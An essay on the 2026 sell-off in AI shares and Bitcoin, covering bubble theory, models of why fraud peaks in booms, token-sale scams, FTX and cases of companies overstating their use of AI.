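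The November figures for Nvidia and the Nasdaq come from Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Both have since recovered a little. The main American indices rose in each of the next two weeks, despite falling on Friday 4 December, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,186.78, which narrowed its fall since 6 October to less than 17.9%. Nvidia was down 7.3% at $139.58 around noon (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%*) and closed down 7.8%, which implies a price near $139, about 43% below its high of $243.37.

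Neither AI decline in the table is as severe as those that began in 2000 and 2021, but the Nasdaq took two and a half years to reach its 2002 low, and the present sell-off is two months old. Bitcoin took a little over two years to pass its 2021 high, in March 2024, while the Nasdaq took fifteen years to close above its March 2000 peak.

### Why AI shares fell

Nvidia was worth about $5.88 trillion at its high, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). By 9 November its shares had fallen 26.6%, to $178.67. Investors were already questioning whether demand for AI would last before the company had problems of its own, MarketWatch reported in *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026).

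Both blockchain and AI assets have had large price swings, but their underlying value differs. Bitcoin fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to below $16,000 a year later. It generates no earnings, so its price depends largely on what other buyers will pay. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive AI model that it said had been trained at low cost. Nvidia's shares are a claim on a business with large profits, which gives investors a basis for valuing them, though those profits depend on continued spending on AI. In both cases, a fall in prices can harm households that invested near the peak.

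On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue 103% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026) and raised its outlook for the following year. Its shares still fell nearly 23% that week. They fell 14% on the Friday, as Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting.

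Bomey also names causes outside Nvidia. Voters in the midterm elections had backed moratoriums on new data centres, which would reduce demand for chips. Credit was tightening, which makes it harder for Nvidia's customers to borrow for their orders. Both parties in Congress were scrutinising exports of advanced chips, which also threatened Nvidia's rival AMD.

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. The company had sold them at $83, and they reached $115.10 that day before closing at $88.91 the next. At that close, investors who bought in the original sale were up 7%, and anyone who bought at the first day's high was down 23%.

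Huang returned as chief executive, and shares recovered for a while. On 4 December, Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing and admitted to "material weaknesses", meaning flaws in the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) quotes one analyst who took some comfort from the notice because it indicated that the weaknesses had not led to misstated accounts. The notice does not settle whether anyone committed fraud, and the inquiry is still open.

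That same day investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was below target and had hardly moved in two months, after a muted response to its latest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in the companies that supply its computing power fell hardest. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12%, and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI, lost 9.5%. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1%. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thought customers were probably switching suppliers rather than abandoning AI, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing well.

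On 4 December, AMD and Broadcom, another chip company, each fell by about 8%. This suggests worries about the whole AI industry, because Nvidia's competitors might have gained if the scandal had been the only problem. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, even though the index lost about 1.5%, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia's own troubles probably account for a good part of its fall by 20 November, which was more than twice as deep as the Nasdaq's.

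### Price as fundamental value plus a bubble

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Qianan Wang and Zen Chen write the price of an asset as

P = F + B

where F is its fundamental value and B is the bubble part. For the share in the earlier example, which trades at $100 against future profits worth $60, B is $40.

A buyer who knows all this may still be willing to pay $100. The standard theory of rational bubbles requires only that investors expect B to grow at the rate of return they demand. Suppose they demand 10% a year, and the chance that the bubble will burst in any year is 20%. B then has to grow from $40 to an average of $44. Since it falls to zero if the bubble bursts, it has to reach $55 if the bubble survives. If the company pays no dividends, F grows to $66 over the same year, so the price will be either $121 or $66. The expected price is $110, which gives investors the 10% return they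 demand.

B has to grow by 37.5% in every year that it survives, and F by only 10%. After five years without a burst, B would be about $197 and F about $97, so the bubble would make up two-thirds of the price. The bubble has about a one in three chance of lasting that long. Prices can therefore rise faster and faster before a crash even if every buyer knows the odds. The argument does not apply to an asset with a known end date, such as a bond that pays back a fixed sum in 2030. Nobody will pay extra for it on the last day, so nobody will pay extra the day before, and so on back to the start.

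To estimate F for a company, add up the cash it is expected to produce, after reducing each year's amount for the wait and the risk. If the cash grows at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, F is next year's cash divided by (r − g). According to *Nvidia's stock selloff* (Zaidi, 2026), Nvidia's shares traded on 11 November at 12.1 times the earnings expected over the next year, their lowest multiple since October 2012. If those earnings all counted as cash, a buyer who wanted a 10% return would need them to grow by only 1.7% a year from then on, a modest rate for a company whose revenue had just doubled. In March 2000, Cisco, which made the internet's networking equipment, traded at more than 100 times expected earnings. Its shares then lost almost 90% of their value and did not return to their old price until December 2025.

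A stock can be overpriced even at a low multiple of earnings. Suppose Nvidia's earnings hold steady for four years and then halve permanently because its customers have finished building. At the same 10% return, the shares would be worth about 6.6 times earnings, little more than half what buyers paid in November. People who disagree about Nvidia's price mostly disagree about how long its sales will last.

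For most tokens, an analyst can't begin this calculation. The exceptions are ether, which earns fees and new ether for people who deposit it to help run Ethereum, and a few tokens that share a project's income. Bitcoin pays its holders nothing, so any estimate of F has to come from its uses.

One way to estimate Bitcoin's underlying value is to treat it as money. If people buy $1 trillion of goods a year with Bitcoin and each coin changes hands ten times a year, the coins in circulation have to be worth $100 billion in total. With about 20 million coins, that makes $5,000 each. If each coin changes hands only twice a year, it makes $25,000 each. So the estimate depends heavily on how long people hold their coins, and they hold them longer when they expect the price to rise. Supporters who see Bitcoin as digital gold would reject this approach, but they have to estimate how much of gold's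 role it will take over, and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of ten or more.

This makes it hard to show that a token is overpriced. A critic can use a company's accounts to argue that its profits won't justify its price. With Bitcoin, a critic can say only that most of the price depends on buyers expecting to resell. That was already true at $16,000, shortly before the price rose almost eightfold to $126,000.

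### A diagnosis for each layer of the AI industry

Underlying value (F) varies a lot between AI companies, even when there are financial accounts to estimate it from. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, May 2026), published five months before the sell-off, divides the industry into layers and describes what supported prices in each and what might undermine them.

| Layer | What supports the price | What could undo it |
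|---|---|---|
| Chips | Actual sales, high margins, scarce supply | A few big customers, orders inflated by the shortage, rival chips |
| Cloud companies | Existing business customers, strong finances | Spending to keep up with rivals that earns little |
| Data centres and power | Limited sites and electricity | Overbuilding, chips that age faster than the loans |
| Model developers | Fast adoption | Heavy computing costs, similar products from competitors |
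| Applications | Software built into daily work | Customers who can easily switch |

One proposed classification has four labels. A buildout is heavy investment supported by plausible earnings, and a boom is fast growth with uncertain but rising earnings. Bubble risk means that prices rise faster than earnings. A fragile bubble also has explosive price growth, dependence on outside funding and worsening finances.

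They judged AI to be a real technological revolution with bubbles among highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. The largest listed infrastructure companies had much better support for their valuations. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres.

The verdict is a judgement based on other people's research. Wang and Chen designed a statistical test of their hypotheses, including one that bubbles are concentrated in certain layers, but did not run it. Many listed companies don't report AI revenue separately, and private companies disclose even less. As the economist Eugene Fama has stressed, if a share looks expensive next to an estimate of F, either the price or the estimate is wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the comparison alone.

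The sell-off complicates the diagnosis, because Nvidia belongs to the layer with the strongest support and still lost almost half its value in six weeks. This doesn't refute the diagnosis, since part of the fall had to do with Huang, and Wang and Chen had warned that a strong chip company could still be overpriced. The harder problem is that the layers buy from one another. When OpenAI's revenue stalled, shares in its cloud suppliers and in chipmakers fell the same day. If a model developer's customers don't materialise, some of the chipmaker's sales were never secure, however good they looked in the accounts. Grading each layer separately misses this risk unless the grades also account for where each layer's revenue comes from.

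### Booms without foolish buyers

A price rise and crash don't by themselves show that buyers were irrational. Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi of the University of Chicago made this case in two papers about technology shares. The first, in 2006, dealt with the Nasdaq in the late 1990s and relied on the fact that uncertainty about growth makes a share worth more. If investors require a 12% return and are sure that a company's cash will grow at 4% a year, its shares are worth 12.5 times next year's cash. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 8%, the shares are worth either 8.3 or 25 times next year's cash, for an average of 16.7. Expected growth is the same in both cases, but the company with uncertain growth is worth a third more because fast growth adds more value than slow growth removes.

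The 2009 paper *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* explains the crash. At first only a few small companies use a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. Investors can hold a little of each company and hardly notice if one fails, so they demand little extra return for the risk. Then good results come in, expected profits rise, and share prices climb. The good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that happens, a disappointment would hurt everyone's income at the same time. Investors can't spread that risk away, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

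A share with expected growth of 5% and a required return of 9% is worth 25 times next year's cash payout. If the required return rises to 11%, the share is worth 16.7 times the payout, a fall of one third even without bad news about the technology. The fall looks like the end of a bubble in hindsight, but nobody could have predicted it because investors did not yet know whether the technology would spread. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railway shares from 1830 to 1861 and internet shares from 1992 to 2005.

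Wang and Chen think this mechanism explains AI better than mania alone does. AI has indeed gone from a specialist bet to something that much of the economy and most share indices depend on. But the model is hard to refute, because it fits almost any rise and fall in prices around a technology that eventually succeeds. It also explains little about tokens, because most of them generate no cash flows to discount and the wider economy has not come to depend on blockchain.

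In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You examined how often a sharp price rise ends in a crash. They were responding to Fama's claim that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. They looked at American industries from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 in which share prices had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points or more. In 21 of the 40, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

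The average return after a run-up was not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. An investor who sold shares in every industry that had doubled would have avoided many crashes without doing much better overall. Crashes were easier to predict when there were other warning signs, such as high volatility, accelerating price gains, and companies selling a lot of new shares. Anthropic's record share sale fits the last of these.

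Nvidia had risen from about $125 to $243 in the two years before its peak, slightly short of doubling. It is also one company, not an industry, so the 21 in 40 figure doesn't give its odds of a crash. The study does show that a big rise doesn't prove a bubble, since about half of the time no crash followed within two years.

### Bitcoin in December 2026

Bitcoin was falling well before anyone in government warned about its encryption. Its price had been sliding since October, when a $6.3 billion breach hit the exchange Binance, according to *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026). It was still around $82,000 on 4 November, judging by *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (Inquisitr, 2026), and near $59,000 by the start of December.

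On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that its AI models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems that secure encryption relies on. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other American cyber-defence bodies called for urgent upgrades to digital infrastructure. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies published a statement in support, as The Korea Times reported in *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026).

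On Thursday Bitcoin fell almost 14% before recovering some of the loss. It fell again on Friday and on Saturday reached $40,952.89, its lowest price since January 2024, according to AsiaOne's *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026). On Monday 7 December it was back at around $48,000, about 45% down for the year.

Others check the signature on a Bitcoin payment with a public key that matches the owner's private key. The system is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

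Nobody in authority said that such a method was ready to use, and the agencies had denied any immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic's finding concerned what future quantum computers might do. On Saturday Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which Tangermann quotes in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026). The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They also said they were speeding up safeguards to stop people from using their models for such attacks.

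The reassurance came with few details, and there were some reasons to doubt it. The NSA had said that recent discoveries affected the security of some systems already in use, and Reuters reported that it was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. Apparently unfounded rumours that an AI had broken a widely used encryption standard had also been spreading on social media. Investors who could not check any of this had to guess how serious it was.

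Anurag Gupta, a finance professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Marketplace in *What's causing crypto's plunge in value?* (2026) that a hacker who cracked the encryption could rewrite Bitcoin's past transactions, and that confidence in it would then "just go to zero". Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered, however, saw a threat to old-fashioned wallets but not to the blockchain itself. Kendrick's account fits Bitcoin's design better. Stolen keys let a thief spend coins, but changing old blocks would also require redoing the mining that protects them. Still, large thefts from old wallets could frighten other holders into selling.

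Bitcoin is also harder to repair than a bank's systems, because a bank's managers can order an upgrade and refund a customer. Bitcoin's independent operators have to agree on new software, and then owners have to move their own coins, which those who have lost their keys can't do. Koray Çalışkan, a professor at The New School, argued that banks should be more worried because their systems are centralised, but was not yet worried about either.

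In a few days, Kendrick halved the bank's forecast for the end of 2027 from $200,000 to $100,000, which was still about twice the market price. F is very uncertain if a specialist's forecast can change this much so quickly and still be so far from the market price.

The warnings explain only part of the fall. Bitcoin lost about $23,000 between 4 November and the start of December, more than the roughly $18,000 it lost between the official warnings and Saturday's low. Similarly, investors withdrew nearly $7 billion from Bitcoin funds in a month, but less than $900 million of that after the Thursday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026). Analysts also blamed expected rises in interest rates, swings in technology shares and a general reluctance to take risks. Hackers had stolen more than $22.3 billion in cryptocurrency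 since 2021, which did not help prices.

The rise in the price of tokens advertised as safe from quantum computers is the best evidence that the warnings did matter, because traders who simply wanted less risk would have sold those tokens too.

The fall was large for a threat that officials called neither immediate nor widespread. If investors thought Bitcoin would end up either unharmed or worthless, a 31% drop, from about $59,000 to $40,953, would mean they had raised the chance of its becoming worthless from zero to 31%. The officials' statements don't support odds that high. Many sellers were more likely reacting to other sellers, or getting out until they knew more. By Monday the price had recovered about a third of the loss.

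Higher interest rates and nervous investors hurt both crypto and AI shares. The crypto sell-off also spread a little to the stock market. American share indices opened lower on the Thursday, and one market analyst thought the sell-off had put extra pressure on risky investments, but the Nasdaq was rising again before noon. Friday's fall in AI shares had separate causes, Nvidia's filing and OpenAI's revenue.

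Progress in AI can now directly reduce the value of tokens. In a single week, investors sold Bitcoin because of AI's advances in mathematics and sold AI shares because OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. A fall in AI shares is therefore weak evidence that the technology has disappointed. Crypto affects AI much less. A lower Bitcoin price does not make chatbots less useful, though new limits on cryptography research would affect the companies that build them. Bitcoin and AI shares both fell that week, so Bitcoin did not protect investors who had bought it as a hedge against an AI bust.

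## Why booms attract fraud

After a crash, investors often learn that some of their money went to liars. FTX, the token exchange, collapsed a year after Bitcoin's 2021 peak. News of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) inquiry into Nvidia, which is still open, came six weeks after the company's shares peaked. Fraud is narrower than hype because it means deceiving people for gain. A founder who invents customers is committing fraud, but one who sincerely overrates a product is only spreading hype. Most of what the victims of fraud lose is transferred to the fraudster.

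### How a boom draws in impostors

Few buyers can judge a new technology for themselves. People who bought tokens in 2017 usually had only a "white paper", a document describing what the founders planned to build, and often the software didn't exist yet. An investor in an AI start-up can watch a demonstration, but it doesn't show whether a program or human workers are producing the answers.

Checking an investment takes time, and rising prices make delay expensive. If a token goes up 10% a week, a buyer who spends two weeks investigating pays 21% more than one who buys immediately. After a few months of rising prices, buyers who skipped the checks have made more money than those who investigated first.

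Professional investors are under the same pressure. For *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters*, Winecoff and Lenhard (2023) interviewed 21 people building blockchain projects and eight people investing in them between May and December 2022. Venture capitalists also told them at industry events that the people whose money they managed were pressing them to invest in blockchain quickly. One investor they interviewed had met chief executives who couldn't explain why they had built on one blockchain rather than another. The investor thought many founders saw a blockchain company as a way to get rich quickly.

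When buyers will pay extra for anything in a fashionable field, a company can raise its value with an announcement that costs almost nothing. This gives people with no interest in the technology a reason to enter the field. Some rename an existing business, and others sell a product that doesn't exist.

A rising market also hides theft. Suppose a fund takes $10 million from savers and the manager steals $4 million. The fund can pay withdrawals as long as deposits keep coming in and few people leave. If prices fall and all the savers ask for their money at once, the fund has $6 million to repay $10 million. Crashes also expose fraud because investors who have lost money start reading the accounts.

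### When fraud peaks

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) showed that fraud would cluster in good times even if every investor were perfectly rational. The usual explanation, that investors get carried away, is therefore not the only possible one.

In their model, a manager asks an investor to fund a project that is either good or bad. The manager knows which it is, but the investor sees only a public report, such as a set of accounts, which is more often favourable for good projects. The investor can refuse, fund the project based on the report, or pay to investigate and find out whether the project is good. A manager with a bad project can falsify the report, which makes a favourable one more likely but has drawbacks for the manager, including the risk of punishment.

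Investigating costs the investor m every time. It saves N, the expected loss on a bad project, only if the project turns out to be bad. An investor who thinks the project is good with probability p will therefore skip the investigation when (1 − p) × N is less than m, which is the same as

p > 1 − m/N

Suppose a bad project loses $50 on average, a good one gains $20, and an investigation costs $10. The investor stops investigating once p, the probability that a project is good, passes 80%. Suppose also that an honest report is favourable for 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and that falsifying raises the share for bad projects to 60%. If falsifying is cheap enough to be worth trying, the model gives these results.

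| Share of projects investors believe are good | What investors do | What managers of bad projects do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Investigate or refuse everybody | Stay honest, since lying won't help |
| 50% to 75% | Fund some favourable reports unchecked | Some falsify |
| 75% to 89% | Fund every favourable report unchecked | All falsify |
| 89% to 94% | Fund some poor reports unchecked too | Fewer falsify |
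| Above 94% | Fund everybody | Stay honest, since they don't need to lie |

Fraud is therefore most common in good times, though not the very best ones. It peaks at the end of a boom because beliefs lag behind the facts. Suppose investors think there is an 82% chance that the boom is continuing, in which case 95% of projects are good, and an 18% chance that it has ended, in which case only 40% are. On average they expect 85% to be good, so they trust favourable reports, and every manager of a bad project lies. Out of 100 projects, they expect 15 to be bad and nine of those to be funded without checks. If the boom has in fact ended, 60 are bad and 36 of those are funded without checks. Even the lying managers would be surprised by the amount of fraud, because each knows of only one bad project.

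In the model, cheaper investigation doesn't necessarily reduce fraud. If it costs $5 instead of $10, the range in which every bad manager lies moves from 75–89% up to 87–95%, so investors still become less vigilant, but later. More informative accounts can make fraud worse, because investors have better reason to trust a favourable report, which makes lying more rewarding. If honest reports were favourable for 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the range would widen to 69–95%. Povel and colleagues concluded that disclosure rules reduce fraud only if they make lying harder.

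In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) found that fraud among American companies going public rose with investors' optimism about an industry but fell when the optimism was extreme. Like any such study, theirs relied on frauds that somebody had uncovered. The late 1990s fit this pattern. Investors funded internet companies with almost no questions, and few of those companies turned out to have falsified their accounts. Investors were also keen on telecoms companies but read their reports, and WorldCom, Qwest and Global Crossing all ended in accounting scandals. According to the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013), the study's sample covered 1995 to 2005, and economists at the SEC responded to it by reviewing when and how they used their staff.

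The model covers managers who make their project look better than it is, but not people who sell tokens, never intend to build anything and disappear. In a market that funds everybody, such people can take the money without falsifying accounts, so the model describes AI start-ups better than it describes the token sales of 2017. It also assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth, which turned out to be false for FTX.

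### What a name is worth

Evidence from the internet boom suggests that a label alone can raise a company's value. A 2001 study by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than market movements would explain. The effect held regardless of how much business a company did online, and the gains did not fade in the period studied.

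After the crash, companies that removed "dot.com" from their names gained about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement, according to Rau. A new name can reflect a real change in strategy, so some reaction is reasonable. But it is hard to explain rationally why adding the label and then dropping it within two or three years would each raise a company's value by more than half.

Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin searched the notices of important events that American companies file with the SEC and found 736 between 2009 and mid-2018 that mentioned blockchain, Bitcoin or cryptocurrency. These came from 224 companies, and the researchers had enough data to study 82. They classed 77% of those 82 as speculative, meaning that the company had no record in the technology or real commitment to it. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*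 (2019), reports that the speculative companies' shares rose strongly but lost most of the gain within 30 days. Investors barely reacted to notices from companies with real blockchain business, perhaps because they already knew about it. Reactions were stronger when Bitcoin was doing well.

A larger study, *I am a blockchain too*, covered 713 announcements around the world and found that share prices rose by an average of about 5% on the day of the announcement. The gains were larger for speculative announcements, for smaller companies and in the months around Bitcoin's 2017 peak. The average is large for a press release, but far smaller than the spectacular gains people remember.

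The most famous of those is the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation, a small, unprofitable drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain on 21 December 2017. Reports of the rise in its share price range from 200%, in Footwear Magazine (2026), to 500%, in a Bloomberg headline that Fortune (2017) reproduced, largely because they use prices from different times of day. The shares had closed at $2.44 the day before. They traded near $13 before the market opened, up about 432%, according to Business Insider's *The Long Island Iced Tea company said it's pivoting to blockchain* (2017). In normal trading they reached $9.49, the 289% rise reported in Bloomberg's *Bubble?*, and they closed at $6.91, up 183%. The SEC later put the rise during the day at more than 380%, which probably includes some of the early trading. The closing price is the best measure of what the new name was worth, because few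 people can have sold at the top.

Investors bought the shares even though the company had no agreement with any blockchain firm and said so. Fortune (2018) reported that by February 2018 the company's market value had been under $35 million almost every day for weeks, down from as much as $67.4 million, and that Nasdaq had told the company it would delist the shares.

The SEC revoked the registration of the company's shares in 2021. It also charged three people with insider trading, alleging that one of them bought 35,000 shares after a tip and sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of more than $160,000 (SEC, 2021). That trader later accepted a $325,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2024). These charges concerned trading on advance knowledge of the announcement. The law does much less to restrict companies that profit from a label without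 lying.

The AI boom has produced a case similar to Long Island Iced Tea's. On 15 April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling maker of wool shoes, said it would leave footwear and rent out AI chips. Its shares rose from $2.49 to $16.99 by the close, according to Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day* (2026), more than three times Long Blockchain's percentage gain. Roytburg (2026), in *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*, reported a rise of over 700% earlier in the day. Two months later the company had a new name, Smartbird, and $100 million of financing, but no customers or data centres, as Constantin (2026) found in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. The financing makes the plan more substantial than Long Blockchain's. Still, the company's market value rose from $21 million on Tuesday to about $148 million on Wednesday, when it had no AI business.

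### Fraud in the token boom

The most quoted estimate of ICO fraud comes from Satis Group, a firm that advised on token sales. In July 2018 it judged that 78% of ICOs were scams. These scams had raised $1.34 billion, about 11% of the $11.9 billion invested in token sales.

Satis labelled 78% of projects as scams, but those projects raised only 11% of the money. Most of that gap comes from what Satis counted. It included any project that advertised a token sale, even if hardly anyone bought. It classed a project as a scam if the founders did not intend to do the work, or if people on message boards and websites had decided that it was one. A copied white paper and a payment address were enough for a project to be counted. Three projects, Pincoin, AriseBank and Savedroid, accounted for $1.31 billion of the scam money, leaving about $30 million for all the others. Buyers in 2017 were evidently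 better at avoiding obvious fakes than the 78% suggests.

Even the 11% is probably too high. AriseBank's $600 million was the company's own claim, and when its founder pleaded guilty to fraud in 2019, the proven losses were just over $4 million. Removing that claim from both totals lowers the share to about 7%. Savedroid's founder said his apparent disappearance had been a publicity stunt. However, Lars Hornuf, Theresa Kück and Armin Schwienbacher found in a 2022 study that fraudulent ICOs were on average much larger than the rest of their sample. They and Satis counted different things, and no estimate of the share is reliable to within a few percentage points.

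FTX did far more damage than all the ICO scams, and the fraud had little to do with blockchain technology. Customers left dollars and tokens with the exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX's software let Alameda owe the exchange so much that any other customer's holdings would have been sold automatically. Alameda spent customers' money on loans, investments, property and political donations. Much of what Alameda held was FTT, a token FTX created. In November 2022 a news site reported how much FTT Alameda held, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX did not have the money to repay them.

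A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for shareholders and $1.3 billion for lenders. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers the full value of their holdings as of November 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000.

FTX's shareholders included some of the most experienced investors in the world. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX and read its audited accounts, but still lost $275 million. Even expensive professional investigation failed to uncover the fraud, because the deception was in FTX's software and in who controlled it.

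People inside the industry disagreed about what counted as fraud. Many of the people Winecoff and Lenhard interviewed called TerraUSD, Terraform Labs' failed stablecoin, a scam or a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors are paid with later investors' money. Others thought the company's founder, Do Kwon, had honestly built a system that wasn't strong enough. Some interviewees had lost money in it. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and received a 15-year sentence, so the harsher judgement was right. But the interviews took place before the SEC had charged anyone, when an outsider would have had to choose between two groups of experts.

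The interviews show how the industry discouraged doubt, but not how common any view was, because the researchers recruited participants from their own contacts and people those contacts recommended. Two participants described a "toxic positivity" in which enthusiasts dismissed critics as spreading fear. Others thought buyers should do their own research, although several had fallen for scams themselves. Public records didn't protect buyers much either. One participant pointed out that anyone could see where Terra's unusually high returns came from, and people invested anyway.

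People reported about $11.4 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up from $9.3 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure was more than half of all losses reported to the center. Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, estimated that scammers worldwide took $17 billion in tokens in 2025 and that hackers stole another $3.4 billion. The October 2026 breach at Binance, at $6.3 billion, was nearly twice the 2025 hacking total.

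The FBI and Chainalysis figures overlap, so adding them would count many losses twice. The FBI counts what victims, mostly American, choose to report. Chainalysis counts payments to addresses it has linked to criminals, and it usually raises its estimates as it identifies more of these addresses. In many of these cases the tokens were only the means of payment. A victim who sends bitcoin to someone pretending to be a police officer has not invested in blockchain, but would probably have had a better chance of getting the money back if they had paid through a bank.

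### AI washing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, complained in 2024 that money pouring into AI had brought hype and "maybe some grifting", as in crypto, and worried that this obscured the science. He had an interest in separating his laboratory from the grifters, though that doesn't make the observation wrong. Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, thought the comparison with crypto reasonable as far as funding went.

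AI washing means trying to win customers or investors by overstating how much AI a product or company uses. So far, much more has been proved in some cases than in others.

The SEC settled its first two cases over false claims about AI in March 2024. It found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had said for years that it fed clients' data into AI to choose investments, when it had no such system. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In January 2025 the SEC made similar findings against Presto Automation, a listed company whose AI took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, when most orders needed human help.

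Criminal courts have dealt with fewer cases. Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, pleaded guilty to inflating its revenue with fake tests of an AI product before the company sold shares to the public in 2020. He received a sentence of a year and a day. The offence took place two years before ChatGPT's release, so the AI label had some value even then.

Charges are weaker evidence than findings or guilty pleas. In April 2025 prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, which had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that its AI could complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines filled in the forms by hand. In June 2024 the SEC made similar accusations against the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up that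 had raised at least $21 million.

The evidence on the largest collapse comes mostly from press reports. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft and Qatar's state investment fund, said that its AI made building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. It had raised more than $450 million before it became insolvent in May 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company had cut its figure for 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million. A story then spread online that its AI was really 700 engineers in India, which former employees disputed. The company did employ many human programmers, but the serious question is whether managers invented sales. If they did, this is the kind of lie that Povel and colleagues' model predicts. Investors in AI companies do ask about revenue, so a struggling company has a reason to fake it.

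The most important AI case of 2026, Nvidia's, also concerns accounting and is still only an inquiry. If it uncovered false sales, the losses would be far larger than in any case so far, and ordinary shareholders would bear them. Allbirds told investors openly what it was doing, and no report of its share jump mentions a fraud charge.

Customers can also be targets. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, announced five cases about deceptive AI claims. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

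### Fraud committed with AI

Some criminals use AI without pretending to sell it. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Other criminals clone a person's voice from a short recording and phone that person's relatives to ask for emergency cash, or use AI to write convincing messages in any language.

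These crimes differ from AI washing. Delphia's clients lost out because its AI didn't exist, whereas Arup lost money because the criminals' AI worked. As AI improves, companies tend to have less need to lie about having it, while criminals' deceptions tend to become more convincing. Voice cloning can also harm people who never invested in anything, and a fall in Nvidia's share price won't protect them.

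The FBI counted about $893 million of reported losses in 2025 from crimes in which the victim mentioned AI, less than a tenth of the figure for cryptocurrency. The true number is probably higher, because people deceived by a cloned voice may not know that AI was involved. Many of these crimes are counted in both figures. Chainalysis found that scams with links to sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much money per operation as scams without them. That doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because the most successful criminals may also be the ones who can afford the tools.

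### Why tokens were easier to fake

In 2017, anyone with a website and a payment address could sell a token to the public. Buyers could not reverse a payment, founders could use false names, and few issuers published accounts. Two of the investors in Winecoff and Lenhard's study were willing to fund people who kept their identities secret, while two others thought this was a serious risk. An AI start-up usually raises money from a few professional funds, which know the founders' names, can demand contracts and bank statements, and can sue. A listed AI company must also answer to auditors and the SEC.

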